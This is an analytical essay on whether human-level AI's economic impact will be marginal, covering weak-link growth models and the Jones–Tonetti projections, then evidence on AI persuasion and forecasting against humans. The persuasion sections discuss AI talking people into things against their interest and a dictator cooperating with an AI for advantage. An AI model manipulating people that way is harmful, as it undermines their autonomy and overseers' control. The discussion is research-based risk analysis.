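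How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists write it as σ, the Greek letter sigma. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, it can do so only up to a point, and if σ is zero, output depends entirely on the scarcest task. The usual formula, which Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, also use, is:

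Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* done, and αᵢ is a weight for the task's importance. Each task's term is αᵢ times Yᵢ raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, and total output is the sum of all the terms, with that whole sum raised to the power σ/(σ − 1). When σ is below 1, the first power is negative, so doing more of a task makes its term smaller. As the amount of one task grows without limit, its term shrinks toward zero and output approaches a ceiling set by the other tasks.

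When σ is one half, the formula works exactly like the average speed of a journey. Each task is a stretch of road, and the amount done is the speed on that stretch. A driver who spends half an hour on a motorway and half an hour in city traffic would still need half an hour for the trip even at infinite speed on the motorway, so no improvement to the car could more than double the average speed.

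### How much output rises when some tasks become free

Suppose that machines can do unlimited amounts of some tasks at no cost. Let *s* be the share of national income that went to those tasks beforehand, and let the inputs to all other tasks stay as they were. In a competitive market, a task's share of income equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. When the terms for the free tasks fall to zero, the sum therefore shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old size. Raising this to the outer power gives the gain:

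new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the right-hand side is 1/(1 − *s*). The table gives the number by which output is multiplied for several values of *s* and σ.

| Share of income that went to the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 |

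Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). Jones and Tonetti conclude that unlimited free software from AI would make the country only about 2 per cent richer if σ is one half, and less if σ is lower.

People who expect an explosion can use the same formula to support their view. If σ is one half, free labour in half of the economy doubles output, free labour in 95 per cent of it multiplies output by 20, and free labour in 99 per cent multiplies it by 100. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore accept the same model and disagree only about how much will be left for people to do.

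The lower values of σ greatly reduce these gains, but the gains at the bottom of the table would still not be marginal. If AI and robots took over 95 per cent of the economy within ten years, output would double even with σ at 0.2, adding nearly eight percentage points a year to growth.

The one-third row is the closest to human-level AI without capable robots. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if half of that, a third of GDP, paid for cognitive work that AI could do without limit. With σ at 0.3, they put the gain at 18 per cent, though their formula gives closer to 19. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* includes an example in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 per cent, which matches the formula with σ at 0.2.

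Whether a gain of that size is marginal depends on how long it takes. Over 30 years it would add a little over half a percentage point to annual growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Over ten years it would add nearly two points, roughly doubling the usual American growth rate of 2 per cent. Conversable Economist predicts that changes of this size will take a few decades, but that prediction depends on the speed of adoption, which the formula does not include.

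The calculation also overstates the gain by treating AI's work as free and unlimited, when AI needs chips and electricity. But it understates the gain by leaving displaced workers idle. If all the desk workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, while the machines' own tasks stayed the same, the labour available for those jobs would double. With σ at 0.3, total output would then rise by nearly half instead of by a fifth. A tax adviser won't become a good electrician in a year, so the gain over a decade would probably lie between those two figures.

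There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model these are upper limits for σ, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. They also note that the share of American business income going to computing equipment rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share of income would have grown.

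This evidence supports the general shape of the model better than it supports any particular value of σ. That makes the size of the gain harder to estimate the more work AI can do. Choosing 0.3 or 0.5 makes almost no difference when AI does 2 per cent of the work, but at 95 per cent, output is 3.6 times its old level if σ is 0.3 and 20 times if σ is 0.5.

### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

The best-known low forecast comes from a simpler calculation. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving. This is a good approximation for small changes, whatever the value of σ.

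He began with estimates that about 20 per cent of American work, measured by wages, was exposed to AI, and that firms would find it worth automating about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. Experiments with early generative AI tools suggested that they cut labour costs by about 27 per cent, or 14.4 per cent of total costs once he allowed for equipment and other inputs. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

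The result depends heavily on the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of them in the same year and arrived at 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. Even an increase of that size could be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in growth.

Acemoglu's figures describe AI that helped people draft text and answer customers' questions. They made his forecast reasonable for such systems, and the weak economic effects up to 2025 fit it well. They are of little use for predicting the effects of human-level AI, which would affect a much larger share of tasks and could replace the labour in many of them instead of saving a quarter of it.

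### Weak links inside software and other jobs

Software development is a useful test because AI has already made one of its tasks, coding, much cheaper. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised the amount of coding far more than the number of software releases. The weak-link model predicts this, because a release also requires somebody to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If writing code made up 40 per cent of the cost of a release and became free, and σ were one half, the number of releases would rise by at most two thirds, however much code AI wrote.

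Other explanations are possible. Agents may write longer programs for the same purpose, or programmers may start projects they never finish, in which case the extra code was worth little. Releases also come later than the code that goes into them, so part of the gap could close with time. Even if review and testing limit releases today, they are cognitive tasks that a human-level AI could also do. The number of releases would then depend on something else, perhaps on how many new programs people want.

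Radiology shows how tasks that AI cannot do can protect a whole occupation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists, because computers would soon read scans better than people. According to Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the remaining ones become more valuable, and Jones thinks wages can rise even if AI automates three quarters of a job. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car takes over the entire job.

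Workers are protected only while some valuable task remains that the machine cannot do, so wages could rise for a long time and then fall suddenly. Radiology is therefore weaker evidence about human-level AI than it first appears. Systems that read scans have not replaced radiologists, but a system that could also consult with surgeons, question patients and write the report would leave them far less to do.

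### Jones and Tonetti's projections

The static formula holds the set of free tasks fixed. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti asked what happens as machines take over more tasks, and how long it takes. They treat AI as the latest stage in more than a century of automation, and use the history of automation to set the numbers in their model. The fullest version of their paper, from 29 March 2026, is marked as preliminary, with a warning that its numbers may change.

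In the model, people or machines can do each task, and a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so switching brings no immediate gain. The gain comes in later years, because the machine keeps getting better at the task much faster than people would have. A combine harvester became worth buying once it was slightly cheaper than threshing by hand, and it has improved ever since.

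To measure this process, Jones and Tonetti combined official data on output, capital and labour since 1950 with an estimate of how many tasks machines did in each decade. Because no such estimate existed, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and their productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity.

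The figures for 2023 illustrate weak links. Machines did 81 per cent of the tasks, but their owners received only 42 per cent of income. The other 58 per cent went to people, who did the 19 per cent of tasks that machines could not yet do.

The method has an obvious weakness, and Jones and Tonetti call their own measurement "heroic". When they assume that machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimates have also changed between versions. In a February 2026 talk, they put the gap at 5 points, according to a summary by Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The general finding that machines improve faster than people is plausible without these numbers, but projections based on them are less reliable than their precision suggests.

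To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They call this feedback a flywheel. Weak links slow it down, because output still depends on the tasks that people do, and people improve by only about half a per cent a year.

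They then run the model at two speeds. In the slower scenario, machines across the economy keep gaining on people by 3.6 points a year, as they have since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. (In February, Jones and Tonetti had put that gain at 19 per cent.) The results for the next 75 years look the same whether machines will eventually do every task or 3 per cent of tasks will always need a person.

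In the faster scenario, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, which gained on people by 9.5 points a year. Growth begins at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this means only that growth would become too fast for the model to describe. In the slides Jones presented on 1 May 2026, the slower scenario is almost unchanged, but growth reaches 13 per cent in the faster one, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere".

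In the version where human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish, growth eventually settles at a steady rate if a certain ratio is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. The numerator is the rate at which people improve plus the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, and the denominator is the economy's initial growth rate. The ratio is about 1 with the historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year and about 2 with the computer industry's 4 per cent. Jones and Tonetti use the same σ in both scenarios, so the difference comes entirely from how fast machines improve and take over tasks.

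AI would be marginal on the growth measure until 2036 in the slower scenario and far from marginal in the faster one. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect the real path to mix them. The faster scenario is a thought experiment, since the American economy is not growing at 4.2 per cent now, but it means that weak links are not enough to keep AI marginal for a decade. The slower result also depends on machines improving at roughly their old pace, and the dispute is about whether AI will break with that pace.

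Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner, even as they delay its benefits.

### Whether the past is a good guide

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. He considers it a reasonable way to measure how much automation contributed in the past, but doubts it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. He was responding to the February version and suggests several changes to it.

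One criticism of the model is that it assumes every new idea makes machines better at all tasks. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes expensive, which gives inventors a strong reason to work on it. This criticism is sound, and it suggests that these tasks would be automated sooner than the model implies. But for a century builders and hospitals have had good reason to save labour, and they still employ enormous numbers of people. The historical automation rate already includes the effect of inventors' efforts to get round the bottlenecks of their day.

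Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that grows through investment in AI instead of through births. This could remove the main constraint in the model, the slow growth of human labour. But it would change the model less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already allow a machine to replace a person completely in any task it can do cheaply enough, and a digital worker is such a machine. The effect would depend on how soon digital workers become good at the tasks people still do, and so on the speed of automation.

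The model may also separate human tasks from machine tasks too sharply. Coey notes that people often use AI as a partner, so progress in AI could make them better at the bottleneck task itself. An electrician might fix a switchboard in half the time with a system that watches through a camera and identifies the fault. Jones and Tonetti would describe this as two tasks, with the machine finding the fault and the electrician repairing it. That description fits, since faster diagnosis doesn't speed up the repair. It fits less well when a teacher uses AI to become a better teacher, because it is hard to tell which part of the lesson the AI provided.

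Coey's broadest objection is that AI may change numbers the model treats as fixed, such as how much each discovery helps researchers make the next one. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, data from before 2023 will understate what research can achieve. He also notes that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI.

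Jones and Tonetti's version dated 18 days after Coey's post partly addresses these points. In its computer-industry scenario, machines improve far faster than in the past, yet growth still takes decades to explode. This is a fair objection to expecting infinite abundance by 2030, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will be marginal, because growth in that scenario leaves its normal range within a few years.

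Economists have another reply, which does not depend on the model. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not change that long-run rate. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) suggested that good ideas become harder to find, so the economy needs each new invention just to keep growing at the same rate. AI could likewise maintain that rate without raising it.

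This record is a strong reason to start from a low estimate. But it covers inventions that each automated some tasks and left most of the thinking to people, and Jones does not regard it as decisive. He described continued growth of 2 per cent as the worst case, and said he found the argument for faster growth persuasive over 25 years, though not necessarily over five.

### Which weak links remain if robots can do physical work

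Physical tasks are the most obvious weak link that human-level AI would leave. Most of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades are physical: calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class. They also list professional sport and negotiating a delicate business deal, but negotiation is cognitive work, and a human-level AI could do it unless the other side refused to deal with a machine.

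Robots have lagged behind software because tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, as the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988. People find walking, seeing and handling objects easier than chess or solving equations because evolution refined those physical skills over millions of years. Jones and Tonetti build this pattern into their account of history, in which machines tend to take over tasks at which people are slow and expensive.

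The critic who writes as Bayesian Investor thinks this lag is about to end. After hearing Jones speak, he wrote in July 2026 that robots would be able to do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and that the economy would be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He believes nearly all his disagreement with Jones is about when those robots will arrive. The value of σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck.

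He is right that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023 and could hardly show the effect of later systems. His evidence for the robots is weaker. He takes a trend in the length of task that AI agents can complete, which the research organisation METR measures mostly on software, and extends it to physical work. He also cites ALOHA Unleashed and π0, two research systems that learned dexterous movements, which show that learning can make clumsy hardware more useful. But a robot that can fold a shirt in a laboratory is still far from one that people would let into their homes to do an electrician's work, and the slow progress of self-driving cars suggests that closing such a gap can take decades.

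A general-purpose robot is possible by 2030, but counting on one would be unwise on this evidence. If it comes much later, physical work could keep human-level AI's effect on growth close to the figure in the table's one-third row until the mid-2030s.

Even if capable robots arrived, some work would remain human because people want a person to do it. Jones says that more people than ever watch humans play chess, although a phone can now beat the world's best player, and that he would rather watch Lionel Messi than robots play football. Such preferences would preserve jobs and could account for a growing share of spending. They would do little to hold back the rest of production, since a country can build more power stations and develop more medicines without holding more football matches.

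The supply of machines would be a more serious limit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, which is a much higher bar than human-level AI. In the paper's model, the scarce factor is the physical capital that the AI needs, such as computers and robots, and the owners of that capital eventually receive nearly all income. Before then, manual workers may be better off than office workers for a time, because it could take longer to replace "human hands than brains".

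Jones and Tonetti's numbers allow a rough estimate of how tight this limit would be. They assume a stock of capital worth two and a half years of output, investment of 20 per cent of output a year, and wear that uses up 5 per cent of the stock each year. New investment therefore adds 8 per cent to the stock each year, or 3 per cent after wear. If machines did all the work and never improved, output could grow no faster than 3 per cent a year, which is within the normal range. If investment doubled, the stock and output would grow by 11 per cent a year. Better machines would raise both figures. A shortage of machines could therefore hide the effect of full automation at first, but not for long once investors saw how much an extra robot could earn them.

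Bayesian Investor also expects weak links after 2030, though he thinks they will mostly be inputs such as energy. AI cannot create land or minerals, as Conversable Economist notes, and it may have to wait for organisations and governments to change. Better technology can reduce how much energy or land a product needs, but new mines and power lines take years to build even when nobody objects.

The need for real-world experiments could also limit AI's effect on research. In his 2025 talk, Jones said that AI could design experiments, interpret the results and choose which experiment to run next, but that somebody would still have to run some of them in the real world. Robots could do the laboratory work, but they could not make a cell culture grow faster or find out in a week whether a drug is safe after five years of use.

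## Whether there is a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve

Some writers generalize from the need to wait for real-world experiments, arguing that beyond a certain point, more intelligence brings hardly any more influence over events. Their argument is mainly about superintelligence, but it also matters for human-level AI, because many forecasts of large effects assume that such systems would soon become much better than people at planning, predicting and persuading.

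### The case for a ceiling

Some outcomes are unpredictable for anyone. Forecasters measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Suppose that, on everything anyone could know today, a government has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the year. A forecaster who gives it a probability of *q* can expect a score of:

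0.7 × 0.3 + (q − 0.7)²

The squared term is the forecaster's own error. Enough skill would reduce it to zero, leaving the 0.21 that comes from chance. Someone who answers "60 per cent" can expect to score 0.22, only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster. If good forecasters are already this close to perfect, a superintelligence could not predict much better than they do.

Better information can lower the floor even when better reasoning cannot. A leaked cabinet memo might raise the government's estimated chance of survival to 95 per cent, and the part of the score due to chance would then fall below 0.05. A related argument for a ceiling is that knowledge comes from the world and not from thought alone. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave a well-known version in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He called the belief that thinking is enough to solve problems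 "thinkism", and argued that nobody could work out how cells age without experiments on real cells, which take time. He also asked why people assume that the limit of intelligence lies far above them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thought that fears of superintelligence treat intelligence as a kind of magic that can solve any problem. On his account, people gain understanding by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, so running an algorithm faster does not produce it. Reading the whole internet would not make a system all-knowing either, because the internet holds a finite amount of data. (Pinker also argued that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, but that is a claim about motives and would not make AI marginal.)

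Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, modelled an AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with probabilities for hypotheses and revises them as data come in. He argued that such a system can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself, and concluded that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

Thought does have to start from evidence, but these arguments don't show how much more anyone could learn from existing evidence. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that biologists had spent decades determining in laboratories. The biologists had not been able to make the same predictions from those data. Mathematics needs no experiments, as the Riemann proof illustrates. An AI can also collect data by searching records, reading sensors or asking people to run tests. Benthall's limit applies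 only to self-modification.

Even clinical trials leave some room for intelligence to help. Narayanan cites them as evidence that the bottlenecks are external, since they often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. But about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so an AI that chose better candidates could double the number of new medicines without shortening the trials. The first of those medicines would still take close to ten years, or longer, to reach patients.

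### Human ability and its tools

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine that computes faster would not far outperform people at most tasks, because computation is not what limits human performance in them. In slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan contrasts these tasks with chess, where computation is the limit and a machine can examine vastly more positions than a player can. In writing, the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge.

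They also deny that biology fixes what people can do. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors, but they can predict elections far better because they have polls, statistics and computers. On this account, an AI should be compared with a trained person who has good tools, which can include AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor drew two predictions from this account in April 2025 and repeated them that September. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expected this to hold particularly against teams, and especially against people with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They set no deadline and did not say how large a lead would be meaningful.

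Scott Alexander objected that the human brain evolved on the African savannah, where nobody gained anything from forecasting as accurately as possible, so it would be a strange coincidence if human forecasting could not be improved on. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more generally that human thought, even in groups and with technology, depends on a brain with tight limits on its size, energy, memory and signalling speed, and that machines do not share these limits.

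Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander ignores their premise. They claim that forecasting takes fairly simple computation, so well-trained teams with simple tools can make forecasts almost as accurate as the available data allow. They say they were never comparing AI with an unaided human on the savannah, and they agree that forecasts will improve as data and training do.

The reply answers the objection as Alexander stated it, since evolution did not design opinion polls. But the brain still limits what people can do with such tools. A person with a search engine still reads one document at a time and can hold only so many considerations in mind. If a tool takes over the reading, the calculation and finally the judgement, it becomes odd to credit the result to human ability. The dispute therefore depends on how much of forecasting and persuasion consists of reading and calculating quickly,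 which experiments can measure.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog, where Alexander published his objection, argued over whether history already shows a limit. One pointed out that the greatest thinkers, from Aristotle to Einstein, seem roughly equal in ability, although the world's population has grown enormously. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because if ability follows a bell curve, population growth would barely raise the top even with no limit nearby. The best of 50 million people would be about 5.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 8 billion only about 6.3.

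### Persuasion since 2025

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of persuasion. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI such as Claude or ChatGPT, and the team did not tell participants which. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change in a control group, whose members had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

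The human persuaders were expert debaters with strong incentives. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

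| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people.

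The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

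So at equal speed the AI argued no better than the best-prepared people, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. But they treated chess as an exception because of speed, and speed also helped the AI in persuasion by text. However, to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled pasting and did not let persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A debater who could paste from a file of prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap.

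None of this tests the prediction, because the experiments measured opinions about policy rather than actions, and nothing suggests that the policies would have harmed the participants. The fourth experiment came closer to a test. Each participant received a £1 bonus, talked to either Claude or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give any part of the pound to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Relative to the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

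If acting "against their own self-interest" only means ending up poorer, the prediction has failed, because the AI outperformed trained professionals in the donation task. But that definition also covers buying a friend lunch. On the more natural reading, the task does not test the prediction, because donors who learn what their money does for children, and decide they care, are acting on their own values. They also risked almost nothing, with only a pound at stake. A direct test would compare an AI with experienced fraudsters at talking people out of their savings. No ethics committee would allow that, so the first good evidence may come from crime figures.

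The prediction has held up better than the reason behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as a task in which human limits are not severe enough for AI to go far beyond people, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's writing speed is a severe enough limit.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares much stronger persuasion to an adult talking a child into something that is bad for the child. The comparison is useful but probably overstates the danger for most people, since adults can take their time, ask a friend or end the conversation. Such persuasion is more worrying where power is concentrated, as in the paper's example of a dictator who helps an AI in return for technology or political advantage. An average over thousands of survey participants is a poor guide to how such a person would respond to months of tailored advice.

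The effects of a single conversation also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

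### Forecasting since 2025

Forecasting offers a cleaner test because predictions can be checked against what happens. In February 2026 the platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

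Winning one tournament does not show that an AI system could beat a team. The Cup ranked entrants against one another on a wide mix of questions, only some of them about geopolitics. The winner of a contest that large is usually lucky as well as skilled. Three places in the top five are harder to attribute to luck, but how much harder depends on how many AI systems entered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has no reason to understate the results.

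ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity with them, meaning that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This result does not support the claim that AI was better.

The questions are also in dispute. ForecastBench uses "dataset questions", about things like share prices and temperatures, and "market questions" from public forecasting platforms. The forecasting firm Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it argues that AI has a built-in advantage where there are long data series and clear base rates, and that clients usually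 need answers about new situations with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the objection is fair, because the prediction was about geopolitics and a question about goals scored does not test it.

There is less evidence about teams. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander put forecasters on a rough scale, with an average person at 0 and perfect foresight at 100. He gave the best AI systems about 30, professional superforecasters 35, and the best human team, under ideal conditions, 40 to 50. Some of these figures are guesses, and AI has improved since. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters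 Are Here* that AI is "at least competitive" with teams of people, but leaves open whether it is better.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, pool the judgement of many traders and so offer another comparison with groups. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the market Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in its history. FutureSearch's portfolio gained 6 per cent between June and September. The first result is remarkable, but people talk about it because it was so extreme. A trader can also make money by finding badly priced questions without being better than experts at geopolitics in general.

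AI has therefore roughly matched trained individuals. Nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms them on geopolitical questions, let alone a strong team with tools. The forecasting prediction, as worded, still holds in late 2026, but by a much smaller margin than when Narayanan and Kapoor made it. *Telling the Future* had said only a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

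The way AI caught up also counts against the view that forecasting takes little computation. He writes that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. He used to think judgement was central to forecasting, but now suspects that people often use it as a shortcut when the full analysis would take too long. Developers can also test a system on a past event using only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and try again. Human forecasters can't practise this way because they remember what happened.

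The wording about tools may soon make the prediction hard to test. If a team is allowed to consult the best AI, it can always copy the AI's answer, so the AI can outperform the team only when people make that answer worse. The phrase "simple automated tools" presumably excludes consulting the best AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say that advances in AI can improve the human side of the comparison. A more informative test would compare a team that uses an AI with the same AI alone.

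It is still an open question whether forecasting has a ceiling just above the best people. Alexander discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film earnings by only 3 to 6 per cent. Alexander responds that leagues work hard to keep sport unpredictable, with salary caps and evenly matched teams. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, the gap in Brier score between professionals and someone who always says "50 per cent" is 0.13, about three times the corresponding gap in the sports study. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters.

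His estimates of the gain are still modest. If a market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent. These numbers come from loose analogies, including one with chess, but they suggest that AI could forecast much better than humans without foreseeing everything.

### Equal skill on a larger scale

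Even if no AI ever forecasts or persuades much better than the best people, AI could still have large effects, because the best people are scarce. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch's system answered in five minutes when asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government and that some of its customers use its forecasts to trade.

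A small advantage can also add up. A casino keeps less than 3 per cent of the money staked on a single-zero roulette wheel, but makes a reliable profit because people play all day. A fund or an intelligence agency that makes thousands of decisions a year could gain a lot from forecasts only slightly better than a rival's.

Persuasion is harder to scale up than forecasting because the person being persuaded has to take part in a conversation. The paid participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments typed for about 14 minutes, and few voters would do that for a campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in September 2025 that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week by choice. A company that controls a popular chatbot would already have an audience, and it could repeat a message before the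 effect of the last conversation wore off. Researchers have not yet tested whether repetition makes the effect last.

The ceiling argument is weakest for tasks that resemble chess. Finding a flaw in software requires no foresight about world events, and an attacker can check immediately whether it can be exploited. Thousands of copies of an AI no better than a good security researcher could search far more code than any human team. Limits on political forecasting would not protect the hospitals and power companies that run the flawed software.

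## What copying, speed and self-improvement would add

A company that has trained an AI to do security research well can run thousands of copies at once, which no employer can do with a person. Copying is one of several advantages that a human-level AI would have over its human colleagues even if it were no smarter than they are. Comparisons with the electric motor omit these advantages, as well as the fact that a motor could not do research on better motors.

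### Abilities that people lack

Copying is probably the most important of the three. A program and its memory are data, so an operator can duplicate them exactly, including whatever the program has learned. Training each new surgeon takes more than a decade, while copying a trained program takes only as long as transferring the file. Genewein and colleagues add that an operator can save a copy, stop it and resume it later without loss, so a firm could run 10,000 copies as analysts for one afternoon.

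Copies need no rest, so each could work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Copies can also think faster with better chips or more chips per copy. Language models can already take in several books in seconds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished between minds that are faster than ours, large groups of minds that work together, and minds that think better. A human-level system would give its owner speed and numbers from the start. The argument about a ceiling on intelligence is mainly about thinking better, so it gives little reason to expect a limit on speed or numbers.

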